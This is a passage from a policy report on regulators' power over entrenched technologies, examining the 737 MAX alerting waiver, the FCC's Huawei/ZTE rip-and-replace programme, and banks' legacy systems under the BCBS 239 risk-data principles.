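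Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. It barred the FAA from certifying any airliner without modern alerting after 27 December 2022. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 already had their certificates, so among the MAX models the deadline could affect only the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions. Aviation Week reports that few people expected it to affect even those two. But the FAA was examining Boeing's work more closely, partly because the Act required it to, and certification took longer than expected.

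Boeing lobbied hard for relief. In July 2022 its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, hinted that it might cancel both models, according to The Columbian. Boeing's two main unions supported relief to protect jobs. So did the pilots' union at Southwest, which had ordered 234 MAX 7s. The American Airlines pilots' union wanted the full upgrade, and the crash victims' families opposed any waiver. Neither model had yet carried a paying passenger, but the resistance came from people whose orders, jobs and plans already depended on the aircraft.

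Congress could have kept the deadline or, as several Republicans proposed, extended it without conditions. Two technical experts who were critical of Boeing suggested a compromise upgrade that would probably cost the company at least $1 billion. That is about a tenth of Boeing's earlier estimate for full compliance, which also included airlines' training costs. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed removing the deadline for the two models in return for safety improvements to every MAX. Congress adopted her proposal in December 2022 as part of a $1.7 trillion spending bill that members had to accept or reject as a whole.

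The waiver exempts any aircraft whose manufacturer applied for certification before 27 December 2020, without naming the two models. The EU's AI Act also uses grandfathering by date for some AI systems already on the market. The table compares what the two laws required.

| Aircraft | 2020 Act | December 2022 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| MAX 7 and MAX 10 | Full modern alerting if the FAA certified them after 27 December 2022 | Two specific improvements |
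| MAX 8 and MAX 9 already in service | No change to alerting | The same two improvements |
| Designs whose makers applied on or after 27 December 2020 | Full modern alerting | Full modern alerting |

Boeing has to pay for the two improvements. One is a synthetic angle-of-attack system, which calculates the angle from other instruments to check the two physical sensors. The other lets pilots silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

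The 2022 amendment thus requires less of the MAX 7 and MAX 10, but it also applies to aircraft that the original deadline would not have affected. This gain was limited because Boeing would have had to develop the same two improvements anyway. As The Columbian points out, European and Canadian regulators had already said they would require them.

### Where the retrofit stands

The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after requiring a redesigned engine anti-ice system and updates to the flight-control software and crew alerting (FAA, 2026). *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification* (Haynes, 2026) reports that the agency certified the MAX 10 on 20 October. By then Boeing had 1,555 orders for the MAX 10. These make up over 30% of its outstanding MAX orders, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026).

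The MAX 10's certification set the dates for the retrofit. From October 2027, the FAA cannot issue an airworthiness certificate for a newly built MAX unless it has the two improvements. From October 2029, nobody may operate a MAX in the United States without them. Under the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the agency will evaluate the changes for the other MAX models, make sure that Boeing sends airlines instructions in time, and monitor the airlines' work. In *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, the FAA told airlines to expect the hardware installation instructions only after the MAX 10's certification, so most of the installation work is still to come in late 2026.

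In December 2022, Boeing expected the MAX 10 to be certified in late 2023 at the earliest, which would have put the retrofit deadline in late 2026. The deadline is now about three years later than that, and more than ten years after the second crash, although nobody had to grant an extension. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to finish the MAX 10 quickly, so the delay looks like a side effect of how Congress wrote the law rather than a tactic.

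In 2024, Congress also directed the FAA to propose a rule requiring public notice and comment before it grants an exception for impracticality. The *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) of the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which advises the FAA, recommends posting each proposed exception on an agency website. It would let the FAA skip this step if the agency expected comments to add nothing new, for instance because it had already consulted the public on a similar case.

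The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which advises the FAA, disagreed with a working group of aviation authorities about when a change counts as significant. The authorities wanted the FAA to consider how important the newer safety standards are, and gave crew alerting as one example. The committee replied that classifying more changes as significant could make safety improvements to older aircraft too expensive to attempt. This is a serious argument for grandfathering, because an airline that cannot buy an improved version of an old design may keep flying the unimproved one.

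### Regulators' power after the crashes

The grounding of the MAX is good evidence that regulators can stop a product airlines rely on, and that entrenchment does not always prevent major changes. China, the European Union, Canada and others acted first, and the FAA followed three days after the second crash, according to the preliminary findings of the House Transportation Committee (2020). The grounding lasted about 20 months, and Boeing had to correct MCAS. By July 2019, the crashes had cost Boeing more than $8.3 billion.

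The MAX, however, was less entrenched than the 737 as a whole. Only a few hundred were in service when regulators grounded it, while thousands of older 737s kept flying. Regulators did not use the grounding to make Boeing install a fully modern alerting system. The European regulator got Boeing to agree to develop the two improvements but cleared the MAX to fly again in January 2021, before either was ready. In the meantime, European and Canadian regulators allowed pilots to silence a false stick-shaker warning by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA did not support this because pulling the breaker could distract pilots from flying.

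Correcting MCAS left most of the cockpit as it was, whereas a new alerting system would have changed the cockpit and required much more retraining. This difference may explain why regulators secured the MCAS correction but not the new alerting system. But MCAS was the main cause of the crashes, so regulators had good reason to treat it as more urgent however much disruption each change involved.

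Another alerting fault on the MAX shows that a repair can be late even when switching costs are not high. In August 2017, Boeing found that the alert for when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. It planned to delay correcting the software until 2020, when it expected to introduce the MAX 10, and it did not acknowledge the fault until after the first crash. The House Transportation Committee found no sign that the FAA had penalised Boeing. The repair was a software update, so concealment and weak enforcement explain the delay better than entrenchment does.

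### Whether a mixed fleet would be less safe

Boeing also argued that a modern alerting system on the MAX could confuse pilots who also flew older 737s. This is plausible, because a pilot who flies an older 737 in the morning and a MAX in the afternoon might, in an emergency, react out of habit or look for a message in the wrong place. An airline could avoid this risk by assigning each pilot to only one generation, but it would lose much of the benefit of commonality.

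However, the confusion would fade as airlines retired their older aircraft, while better alerts would help for as long as the MAX kept flying. If this argument were enough on its own, it would also rule out almost any improvement to a cockpit that many pilots already know. The 737 fleet was also never completely uniform, since some overseas airlines may not have installed the alerts that Boeing added after earlier accidents. The 2022 amendment adds another difference by requiring the two improvements on the MAX but not on older 737s.

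Small differences between alerting systems may be safe even when large ones are not. Researchers could test this in simulators by comparing the mistakes of pilots who alternate between two systems with those of pilots who use only one. They cannot use the 737's long safety record instead, because no 737 has ever had the modern system.

If the risk of confusion is real, Congress may have been right to accept two narrower improvements instead of full modern alerting. Even so, its practical power was limited. It could legally have kept its deadline, but it gave way when keeping it could have ended two Boeing aircraft programmes.

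## Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from telecom networks

Congress left Boeing to pay for the safety improvements to the 737 MAX, but it offered to cover smaller carriers' costs of replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment. At first it provided less than half the money. The carriers had the same legal duty to remove the equipment before and after the rest of the money arrived, so the programme offers some evidence of how much a regulator's practical power depends on who pays.

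### Why network equipment is hard to replace

In a mobile network, radios and antennas on towers exchange signals with phones. The radios connect to the core, a set of computers and routers that identifies customers, directs their calls and data, and connects to other networks. Some customers also have the carrier's equipment at home, such as a router. All these parts have to work together, so a carrier can rarely replace one without changing others.

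In May 2026, the FCC gave 27 carriers more time to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, in an order that described how replacing one part of a network depends on other parts. Point Broadband could not remove the Huawei routers at its own sites until it had changed the equipment at 1,500 customers' premises, which required each customer's cooperation. Pine Telephone began installing a new core router in January 2026, but then learned that its supplier had specified one that did not work with its network. Pine expected the right router at the end of May, followed by another ten weeks of tuning.

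Service also has to continue during the work. Gogo, which provides internet on aircraft, told the FCC that it could not run its old and new networks at the same time. It therefore had to switch the whole country at once. Before the switch, it had to test the new software in flight, get FAA certification and update its customers' systems. The final software was many months late. AIN (2026), an aviation news service, reported that customers with old equipment would stay connected during the extension, while those who had already upgraded would have to wait until November for the faster service.

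Late parts, limited transport and environmental rules also delay work on towers. Viaero Wireless said that a crew could not start until every part had reached the site, so a few late parts could hold up several sites. Northern Michigan University was waiting for steel for three towers. In Alaska, Copper Valley Wireless delivers materials to towers by helicopter when the weather allows, and TelAlaska relies on barges that run only from about May to September. Pine Belt Cellular could not work on one tower until the owner removed a migratory bird's nest, which environmental rules did not allow before September.

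Permits can take even longer. Union Telephone had 115 sites on government or Tribal land, where it said a permit typically took 15 months and had sometimes taken 30 or even 51. Carriers had 12 months to finish once full funding arrived. Union could have applied for permits earlier, but a carrier that does not know whether it can afford a new tower may be reluctant to settle on a design.

Most of the cost of replacing Huawei and ZTE gear comes from equipment and construction, whereas much of the cost of changing the 737's cockpit came from retraining pilots. A government can pay for equipment and construction fairly easily, but its money can't prevent delays in winter, when the barges don't run.

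### Funding and deadlines

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act became law in March 2020, and Congress provided $1.9 billion for it that December, according to the Congressional Research Service. The approved costs in carriers' applications came to $4.98 billion, which was $3.08 billion more than Congress had provided. When the FCC approved the applications in July 2022, it gave priority to carriers with two million customers or fewer and covered 39.5% of each one's approved costs. These carriers still had to remove all the suspect equipment, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025).

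Each carrier had one year to obtain its first payment and another year to finish, but the FCC granted a series of extensions in 2023 and 2024. In December 2024, Congress authorised the FCC to borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC borrowed the full amount in March 2025 and, in April, raised the smaller carriers' allocations to 100% of their original approved costs. It made the first new payments on 8 May 2025, which set the main deadline one year later, on 8 May 2026. The FCC later repaid the loan with proceeds from a radio-frequency auction, Broadband Breakfast reported.

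By 15 June 2026, carriers had certified 53 of the 126 projects as complete, meaning they had removed, replaced and disposed of all the suspect equipment. They had finished closeout, the final review of paperwork and spending, for 12 projects.

Most of the others had extensions of up to six months. To show that a delay was not its fault, a carrier has to identify the obstacle, explain how it caused the delay, describe what it did to limit the delay and show how it will meet a new date. It also has to supply documents where appropriate, such as a supplier's emails about late deliveries.

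In March 2026, the FCC refused two requests because they lacked this detail. The Waxahachie school district had sent a single sentence about a worldwide shortage of computer memory. WorldCell Solutions had mentioned problems with a supplier but had not explained why they were beyond its control. WorldCell applied again in April, giving a fuller account and also citing the memory shortage, and the FCC granted its extension in May. The refusals show that the FCC demanded evidence, but not that it would have enforced the deadline against a carrier that documented a good reason for missing it.

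The 27 carriers in the May order held 65 of the 126 projects. The table groups them by the main reason the FCC accepted.

| Main reason for the extension | Carriers | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Late equipment, software, construction materials or disposal services | 13 | 36 |
| Permits, leases and similar approvals | 7 | 16 |
| Weather | 3 | 3 |
| Access to customers' premises | 2 | 8 |
| FCC hold on payments | 2 | 2 |

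Viaero accounts for 22 of the 36 projects in the first row. When this one company finishes, the programme's completion rate could rise by 17 percentage points.

The table is also an incomplete account of what caused the delays, because nearly every carrier gave several reasons and the FCC discussed only the strongest. The legal test encourages carriers to emphasise events beyond their control, so a carrier that was late because it had planned badly would have no reason to say so.

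In May, the FCC wrote that it expected no further extensions to be necessary. In June, it gave more time to four carriers not in the May order (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*). In September, it granted second extensions to four carriers that were in the May order (FCC, 2026, *Streamlined Resolution of Requests*). One was NfinityLink, which now has until 8 March 2027. It had received defective power equipment, lost a supplier that missed a delivery date and suffered a ransomware attack.

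The extended deadline for most of the carriers in the May order was 8 November 2026. The FCC must report to Congress every 180 days, so its next report is due in December.

### Whether full funding sped up the work

The jump from 13 certified projects in December 2025 to 53 in June 2026 exaggerates how much work carriers finished in those six months. Some carriers had certified their projects before full funding arrived. The new money let them do more work, and they then had to certify again. The FCC left these carriers out of its December count unless they had certified again or completed closeout, so that count was lower than the one it had reported six months earlier.

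The FCC also estimated that carriers had finished all the work on 21% of projects in December and 42% in June. By this measure, completions doubled instead of quadrupling, but the two percentages may not be comparable. The FCC said the December estimate combined certified projects with 23 carriers that had reported finishing but had not yet certified. If each of those carriers had one project, the total would be 36, or 29% of the programme, not 21%. The 53 certified projects in June make up 42% on their own, so the June estimate may leave out carriers that had finished but not certified.

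The increase was about 17 or 27 projects, depending on which December figure is right, plus any that carriers had finished but not certified by June. Either way, carriers were finishing projects faster than before. In January 2024, a year and a half after the FCC approved the applications, only five carriers had certified completion, according to Industrial Cyber's *FCC's Reimbursement Program shows progress in removing national security risks*.

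Carriers made faster progress after full funding, but they had also had more time to plan and build, and they faced a new deadline. Their reports to the FCC are better evidence that the money helped. Carriers listed lack of funding among their main obstacles until April 2025, and by December none cited it.

The FCC had put payments to two carriers, SI Wireless and Flat Wireless, on hold. SI Wireless told the FCC that the hold was the only reason it could not meet the deadline. Flat Wireless had destroyed all its Huawei equipment but said it could not make enough progress on the replacement network without the money. Both had an interest in blaming the hold, but their accounts fit the wider pattern.

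The funding shortage slowed the programme, but some carriers had certified completion while they were entitled to only 39.5% of their approved costs. These carriers may have had smaller projects or more money of their own.

Once removal was fully funded, the remaining obstacles were mostly practical. The table shows the share of carriers that reported each obstacle in their latest updates before the FCC's reports to Congress.

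| Obstacle | June 2025 report | December 2025 report | June 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or unavailable equipment | 39% | 17% | 35% |
| Shortage of workers | 9% | 9% | 15% |
| Weather | 17% | 4% | 15% |
| Permits and access to leased sites | No figure | No figure | 11% |

The 2026 increases don't necessarily mean conditions got worse. The FCC based the June 2026 figures on 80 updates, and carriers stop sending updates once they certify completion. As the easier projects finish, projects with serious problems make up a larger share of those remaining. Carriers seeking an extension also had more reason to report obstacles as the deadline approached.

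Some shortages got worse, however. Viaero said the construction of data centres, including those for AI, had increased demand for the power equipment it needed. NfinityLink told the FCC that, for the same reason, a new supplier might need up to 12 months to deliver core network equipment. Several carriers also had to compete with large carriers or publicly funded broadband projects for tower crews.

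The early funding shortfall probably contributed to these later shortages. New Wave ordered its remaining equipment in July 2025, three months after full funding arrived, and did not receive all of it until April 2026. If Congress had provided the full amount in 2022, many carriers could have ordered equipment before demand from data centres grew so much. Because carriers shared a deadline, dozens of them also needed equipment and crews in the same year.

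By the end of May 2026, the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30% of the original cost estimates. Approved claims had grown by only about $160 million in six months, even though carriers were finishing more projects. Carriers normally have 120 days after their deadline to submit their remaining claims, so it is too early to tell whether the estimates were too high or many claims are still to come.

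### How much of the security risk remains

A carrier can miss its project deadline even after it has removed the suspect equipment or stopped using it. At least six of the 27 carriers in the May order said they had removed all of it or were no longer running any. Advantage Cellular, for example, was waiting for three pieces of replacement equipment. Southern Ohio Communication Services had installed its new equipment but could not get a disposal company to take the old equipment in time. By late July, Copper Valley had removed and disposed of all its suspect equipment but was still connecting two gateways in its new core network.

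The number of certified projects therefore understates how much the programme has reduced the security risk. But the delay prolonged the risk for Viaero's 22 projects, because the company planned to finish removing its Huawei equipment only by the end of 2026.

These accounts come from the carriers, and the FCC has had some trouble checking such claims. In May 2026, it proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications for twice refusing access to inspectors. A Utah broadband provider agreed to pay $11,000 after admitting it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

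Such penalties are tiny compared with the cost of replacing a network, but the FCC can make stronger threats. A carrier that breaks the programme's rules and does not correct the violation must repay everything it has received, and the FCC may exclude it from other subsidies. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Clarifies Reimbursement Eligibility of Costs* (2026) explains that carriers can claim for some administrative work done after their deadline, but not for physical removal, replacement or disposal, so a carrier that misses its final deadline pays for the rest of that work itself.

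Funding thus gave the FCC more power over the carriers, because it reduced their switching costs and allowed the agency to demand its money back.

The FCC has been more cautious about equipment that it is not paying to replace. In June 2026, it banned imports of virtually all equipment from a list of companies that includes Huawei and ZTE, including products it had previously authorised. But it did not require firms to replace equipment they were already using, although it acknowledged the security risks, according to a policy brief by the think tank FDD (2026). Grandfathering existing equipment in this way is what one would expect if entrenchment limited the agency. It could also reflect a judgement that some of the older equipment is not dangerous enough to justify the expense of replacing it.

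The FCC first rejected applications from Level 3 Communications, which is outside the group of smaller carriers, because it lacked the money to fund them. In April 2025 it approved them and allocated Level 3 the remaining funds, which covered only 29.79% of the company's approved costs. Level 3 has until 27 May 2027 to finish the work. Finishing on time would suggest that a larger company can carry out such an order without full reimbursement.

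### Britain, Germany and the European Union

European governments have generally expected operators to pay for removal. They have also given them more time or required them to remove less.

The British government announced in July 2020 that operators would have to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment by the end of that year and remove all of it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It estimated that its restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. Parliament gave the government specific legal powers in 2021, and ministers issued the formal order in October 2022.

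The order also set interim deadlines. Operators had to reduce Huawei's share of their 5G radio networks to 35% by the end of July 2023 and remove its equipment from the core by the end of that year. Ministers had originally proposed January 2023 for both steps but allowed more time after operators raised concerns about the pandemic and supply problems. BT, one of the largest operators, still missed the core deadline, though it had moved most of its core traffic off Huawei equipment by then. The government kept the 2027 deadline, so the extensions gave operators more time for the interim steps without reducing what they eventually had to remove.

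Many German operators relied heavily on Huawei in their radio networks. In July 2024, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica agreed with the government to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026. They also agreed to replace Huawei and ZTE management software in the networks that link the core to towers and customers by the end of 2029. The operators could keep Chinese-made antennas and other radio hardware. Germany avoided much of the most expensive work, which is done on towers, by accepting a weaker change.

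| Country | What operators have to remove | Main deadline | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (smaller carriers in the programme) | All covered Huawei and ZTE equipment | 8 May 2026, with individual extensions | Federal government, up to the approved amount |
| United Kingdom | Huawei equipment in 5G networks | End of 2027 | Operators |
| Germany | Huawei and ZTE components in the 5G core, then management software elsewhere | End of 2026 for the core, end of 2029 for the software | Operators |

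The EU has relied on recommendations it published in 2020, which member states have applied unevenly. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed making removal compulsory. Once the EU published a list of high-risk suppliers, mobile operators would have three years to phase out key components from those suppliers. The European Parliament and national governments must approve the proposal before it binds operators.

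The British case shows that a government can get operators to remove equipment without reimbursing them, at least when the operators are large and have several years to act. A national operator can replace much of its equipment when it would have upgraded anyway, and can spread the cost over millions of customers. A rural American carrier has far fewer customers to share the cost of a tower, and some of them may have no other network if the carrier shuts down.

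Removal was technically feasible for such carriers from the beginning, as those that finished early showed. The FCC also had the same legal power in 2022 as in 2025. But until Congress provided the rest of the money, the FCC could not fully enforce the order without risking the service that the carriers' customers relied on.

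## Legacy computer systems and bank risk-data rules

After the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors asked the world's largest banks to be able to add up their risks quickly and accurately. This task was less definite than the one the FCC set for telephone carriers, because the FCC could list the equipment they had to remove. Many banks had to change old computer systems that customers relied on every day. The deadline was January 2016, but by June 2022 only two of 31 banks fully met the standard.

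### Why banks keep old systems

A bank's core system is its main record of customers' accounts. It stores balances, adds and subtracts payments, calculates interest and charges fees. Many other systems depend on it. A cash machine checks the core before paying out, the mobile app takes balances from it, and the finance department takes totals from it at the end of each day. Some core systems still contain programs that banks wrote in the 1970s. These core systems are legacy systems, meaning they are old and hard to replace but still run essential work.

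These systems are hard to change because of everything banks have connected to them, not just because they are old. Many are fast and reliable. Each time a bank introduced cash machines, telephone banking or an app, programmers linked the new service to the core system, often without recording exactly how. Suppose a core system produces a file of balances every night for the branches. Years later, someone starts using the same file to check for fraud and tells nobody. An engineer who then changes the file's format will break the fraud check without knowing it existed.

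Few people can trace such links. Many old banking programs are written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that few young programmers learn, and the staff who remember why a program works as it does eventually retire. A bank can hire COBOL programmers, but they still have to learn how the bank's programs fit together.

The bank also has to keep operating during the change. Moving all its accounts in one weekend is quick but leaves little chance to recover if something goes wrong. Moving them in groups limits the damage from a mistake, but the bank then has to run two systems and keep them consistent. In any one year, patching the old system is usually cheaper than either option. But patches add more connections, so the cost of switching tends to rise the longer the bank waits.

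### TSB's failed migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer system in 2018, and the move went badly. It had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' computers, which its contract let it use until 2024. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of British banks, described the Lloyds platform as stable and resilient in its *Final Notice* (2022). TSB wanted to leave anyway, partly to save money and partly to control changes to its own systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell, which made a takeover bid for TSB in 2015, planned to move TSB to a new version of Sabadell's platform by the end of 2017.

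TSB chose the date and then fitted the work to it. It later acknowledged that the target was "deliberately ambitious" and "based on very little information". When the project fell behind, TSB postponed the move to 2018 but announced the new date before finishing the new plan. The project soon fell behind that plan too, and TSB cut back some of the testing.

One especially harmful cut was to the testing of the new platform's two data centres, which would run at the same time so that one could take over if the other failed. In the final weeks, TSB's technology staff informally agreed with the supplier, a Sabadell subsidiary, to test only one of them. They did not see this as a risk and did not refer the decision to senior committees. After the move, errors in how the two centres worked together cut customers off from the app and internet banking.

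TSB moved most of its operations over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018 and could not go back. The account data arrived intact, but the services built on it failed. The problems affected all 550 branches and a significant proportion of customers, and TSB did not return to normal until December, according to the Bank of England. TSB paid £32.7 million in compensation. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how banks treat customers, together fined it £48.65 million. The PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 (*Final Notice*, 2023).

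The TSB episode shows why a supervisor might hesitate to make banks replace their systems faster, although no regulator had ordered TSB to move and better planning and testing might have prevented much of the damage. The PRA considered it ambitious for TSB to move to a newly built platform in under three years, and TSB was much smaller and simpler than the global banks that supervisors were asking to improve their risk data. Regulators in Britain and the EU have since written separate rules on banks' technology suppliers.

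### What the risk-data principles ask

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors from many countries. Its standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. In January 2013 the committee published *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, usually called BCBS 239 after its document number.

The Committee wrote the principles because the financial crisis that began in 2007 had shown that banks' computer systems and data were inadequate for managing their risks. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, other banks urgently needed to know how much it owed them. This can be hard to work out because a bank may have lent money to a company, traded derivatives with it and bought its bonds. Three departments may record these in three systems, each under a slightly different version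 of the company's name. Staff then have to find and combine the records by hand, which may take days when the bank has only hours.

BCBS 239 contains 14 principles, of which 11 apply to banks and three to supervisors. The 11 for banks fall into three groups:

- Two cover the foundations. The board and senior managers must take responsibility for risk data, and the bank needs data structures and computer systems that can support the other principles, even in a crisis.
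- Four cover combining data, which has to be accurate, complete and up to date. The bank also has to be able to answer unexpected questions, such as how much it has lent in a country that has just gone to war.
- Five cover the resulting reports, which have to be accurate, comprehensive and clear and reach the right people often enough.

The principles allow a bank to keep its old core system if it can still combine and trace the data in it, and supervisors accept some manual work where the risks change slowly. This flexibility lets banks avoid the most dangerous migrations, but it also leaves a lot of room to dispute whether a bank complies.

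Banks had until January 2016 to comply if regulators had identified them by November 2012 as globally important because their failure could endanger the financial system. Banks identified later had later deadlines.

### Ratings from 2017 to 2022

National supervisors rate each bank on each principle from 1 to 4. A 4 means the bank fully complies, a 3 that only minor work remains, a 2 that significant work remains, and a 1 that the bank has not adopted the principle. The table combines results from the 2020 and 2023 editions of the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation*. The 2023 edition, published in November, uses data from June 2022.

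| Assessment | Banks fully compliant with all 11 principles | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | Starting point for comparison |
| 2019 | 0 of 34 | Higher than in 2017 for every principle |
| 2022 | 2 of 31 | Lower than in 2019 for some principles, including governance, timeliness and the accuracy of reports |

In 2022, no principle was fully met by all 31 banks. Progress had also nearly stopped. The average rating across all the principles rose by only 0.03 points between 2019 and 2022, according to figures from the consultancy PwC reproduced in *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026).

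However, counting only fully compliant banks makes the results look worse than they were. A bank with ten 4s and one 3 is excluded, although it has only minor work left. By 2022, most banks had 3s and 4s, so they had acted on the rules, but late and incompletely.

The standard also became harder to meet, so a bank's rating could fall even if its data had not got worse. Between 2017 and 2019, every average rating rose while the number of fully compliant banks fell from three to zero. The Basel Committee attributed the fall partly to closer analysis and to banks' widening the scope of their projects. It also suggested that stricter inspections and weaknesses exposed by the pandemic might explain some of the lower ratings in 2022.

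Banks were too optimistic about when they would fully comply. In the 2019 assessment, 29 of the 34 banks expected to do so by the end of 2021. Some banks also considered themselves fully compliant while still running multi-year programmes to repair widespread data problems. According to the Basel Committee, most of these banks read the principles more narrowly than their supervisors did.

### Europe's tougher approach and the 2026 note

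The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has since increased the pressure. According to Kutler, the ECB published a guide to its expectations in May 2024 and made risk data a priority for 2025 to 2027 because some banks had still not addressed major shortcomings. It planned on-site inspections, targeted reviews and annual questionnaires, and warned banks that it would escalate its measures if they did not improve. It also acknowledged that banks had made major progress.

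The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a short note from January, was milder. It described many of the same obstacles as before. Banks still struggled to trace data from its origin to its final use, partly because of legacy systems. At some banks, resistance to change and inattentive senior managers still slowed the work. The note set no new expectations and gave no new ratings, so we cannot tell from it whether the ECB's approach has produced better results than gentler supervision elsewhere.

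### Old systems, thin budgets and mild enforcement

The Basel Committee gave differing explanations for the slow progress in its 2023 report. In one passage, it attributed the delay largely to fragmented technology, legacy systems and manual processes. Elsewhere, it largely blamed boards and senior managers who had not prioritised the work or taken responsibility for it, as well as the difficulty of improving the technology. It found that banks' programmes were often underfunded and too limited.

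These causes are hard to separate. Boards can easily postpone expensive work that has no visible benefit to customers, so entrenchment can lead to underfunding. But a bank that never properly funded the work has not shown that it couldn't do it. Telephone carriers could reasonably blame a lack of money when Congress had funded less than half of their costs, but the world's largest banks have a much weaker excuse.

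There is still good evidence that the old systems mattered. In 2019, supervisors found that nine banks fell materially short of the principle on data and computer systems, for reasons that had changed little over the years. Banks that expected to comply only after 2020 had their main difficulties with data and computer systems. One repair often had to wait for another, and partial solutions delayed later work. The Basel Committee also warned that strong management alone could not overcome obstacles such as legacy technology.

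Two banks did comply fully, however, so at least some banks could meet the standard. The Committee does not name them, so readers cannot check whether they had simpler systems or worked harder. Banks have also made other large system changes under pressure from regulators, such as those needed to stop using LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark.

Several jurisdictions supported the principles but never wrote them into their national rules, so they did not require banks to comply. If banks there fell short, the reason may be the lack of a binding rule rather than regulators' lack of practical power. The Committee does not publish ratings by country, so outsiders cannot compare banks under binding rules with the rest.

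Even supervisors who could take stronger measures relied mainly on follow-up letters and on making banks commission independent reviews. They very rarely restricted a bank's business or its payments to shareholders, or imposed a capital add-on, which makes a bank fund more of its activities with shareholders' money. The Committee urged them to consider such measures, along with fines, where banks had made too little progress on serious, long-standing problems.

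Dependence is a weak explanation for this restraint, because supervisors can fine a bank or limit its dividends without interrupting cash machines or payments. Supervisors may have feared that more pressure would lead to rushed migrations like TSB's. They may also have considered the remaining risk too small to justify harsher measures, since most ratings were already 3 or 4. Until supervisors use stronger measures more often, the ratings are better evidence of how banks respond to mild pressure than of how much regulators could get them to change.

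### Citigroup under binding orders

Citigroup, one of the largest US banks, is a test of stronger enforcement. In October 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined its main subsidiary, Citibank, $400 million for long-standing failures in risk management, data and internal controls. The agency also issued a binding order that required Citibank to correct these failures and to get the agency's agreement before any significant acquisition (OCC, 2020). If progress was too slow, the OCC could restrict the bank's business further or require changes to its management and board. The Federal Reserve issued a separate order to the parent company.

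The OCC relied on its own standards for large banks, not on BCBS 239, but it wanted many of the same improvements. According to JD Supra's *Citigroup Fined $400 Million by Banking Regulators*, the order required the bank to modernize its systems, reduce manual work and carry out a "thorough redesign" of its data architecture. Citibank had recently shown the need for these changes by accidentally sending about $900 million to creditors of the cosmetics company Revlon. Staff had made the payment manually, according to Banking Dive.

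By July 2024, almost four years later, Citibank had missed several of its targets. The OCC (2024) fined it another $75 million that month and amended the order to make sure the bank put enough resources into the work. The agency's acting head said Citibank had made meaningful progress overall but had persistent weaknesses, particularly in its data. The Federal Reserve (2024) fined Citigroup $60.6 million on the same day for similar reasons. The OCC did not announce further restrictions on the bank's business, although it had reserved the power to impose them.

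In December 2025, the OCC withdrew the 2024 amendment, concluding that the bank's safety no longer required it. The 2020 order stayed in force. Citi (2025) said at the time that most of its improvement programmes had reached or nearly reached their goals.

Almazora (2026), in *Citi sees Q3 profit jump as wealth unit books record $38B*, reports that Citigroup's internal auditors rejected some of the bank's work on tracing data, which briefly slowed progress. Its chief executive, Jane Fraser, said about 90% of the required work was complete. PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026) reports that, in October 2026, Citigroup was aiming to give regulators its final audit by the first quarter of 2027. The OCC and the Federal Reserve must then decide whether to lift their orders.

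A new error may make them more cautious. In November, International Business Times' *Citi Forced To Inject Capital After Underestimating Risky Assets By $35 Billion* (2026) reported that a British subsidiary had measured the risk of some trades with an internal model that regulators had not approved for trades of that kind. The subsidiary therefore appeared to need less capital than it did. According to Butcher's *This could be good news for Citi people*, Citigroup said that it had corrected the problem and that the subsidiary had always met the regulatory minimum. The error raises doubts about Citigroup's controls, but it does not show that old computers were to blame.

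Citigroup's experience makes it hard to blame all the delay at large banks on mild enforcement or a lack of money. It faced binding orders and repeated fines, and spent $3.3 billion on its improvement programme in 2025 alone, but six years after the first order it still had not finished. The orders did lead to a great deal of work and, by Citigroup's account, most of the required improvements, which fits the view that entrenchment slows change without preventing it.

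Citigroup is only one bank, though, and regulators singled it out because its problems were serious, so a typical bank might have complied sooner. The three fines were also small for a company of its size. They totalled $535.6 million, less than a sixth of what the programme cost in 2025 and about nine days of profit at Citigroup's rate in the third quarter of 2026. The limit on acquisitions may have mattered more than the fines to a bank that wanted to grow. The OCC could have restricted the bank's business further in 2024, and nobody knows how much sooner Citigroup would have finished if it had.

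## Mandates that succeeded, came late or went unenforced

The 737 MAX's cockpit alerts, the Huawei equipment in rural networks and the risk data at large banks are well documented largely because change was slow or incomplete. These cases therefore cannot show how often entrenchment defeats a mandate.

Suppose regulators issue 100 orders to change entrenched technologies, and 80 succeed. If historians write about 15 of the 20 failures but only 5 of the successes, their readers will think that 75% of such orders fail, when the true figure is 20%. Readers who study only failures may also notice that all of them involved high switching costs and blame those costs, without learning that the successes involved them too.

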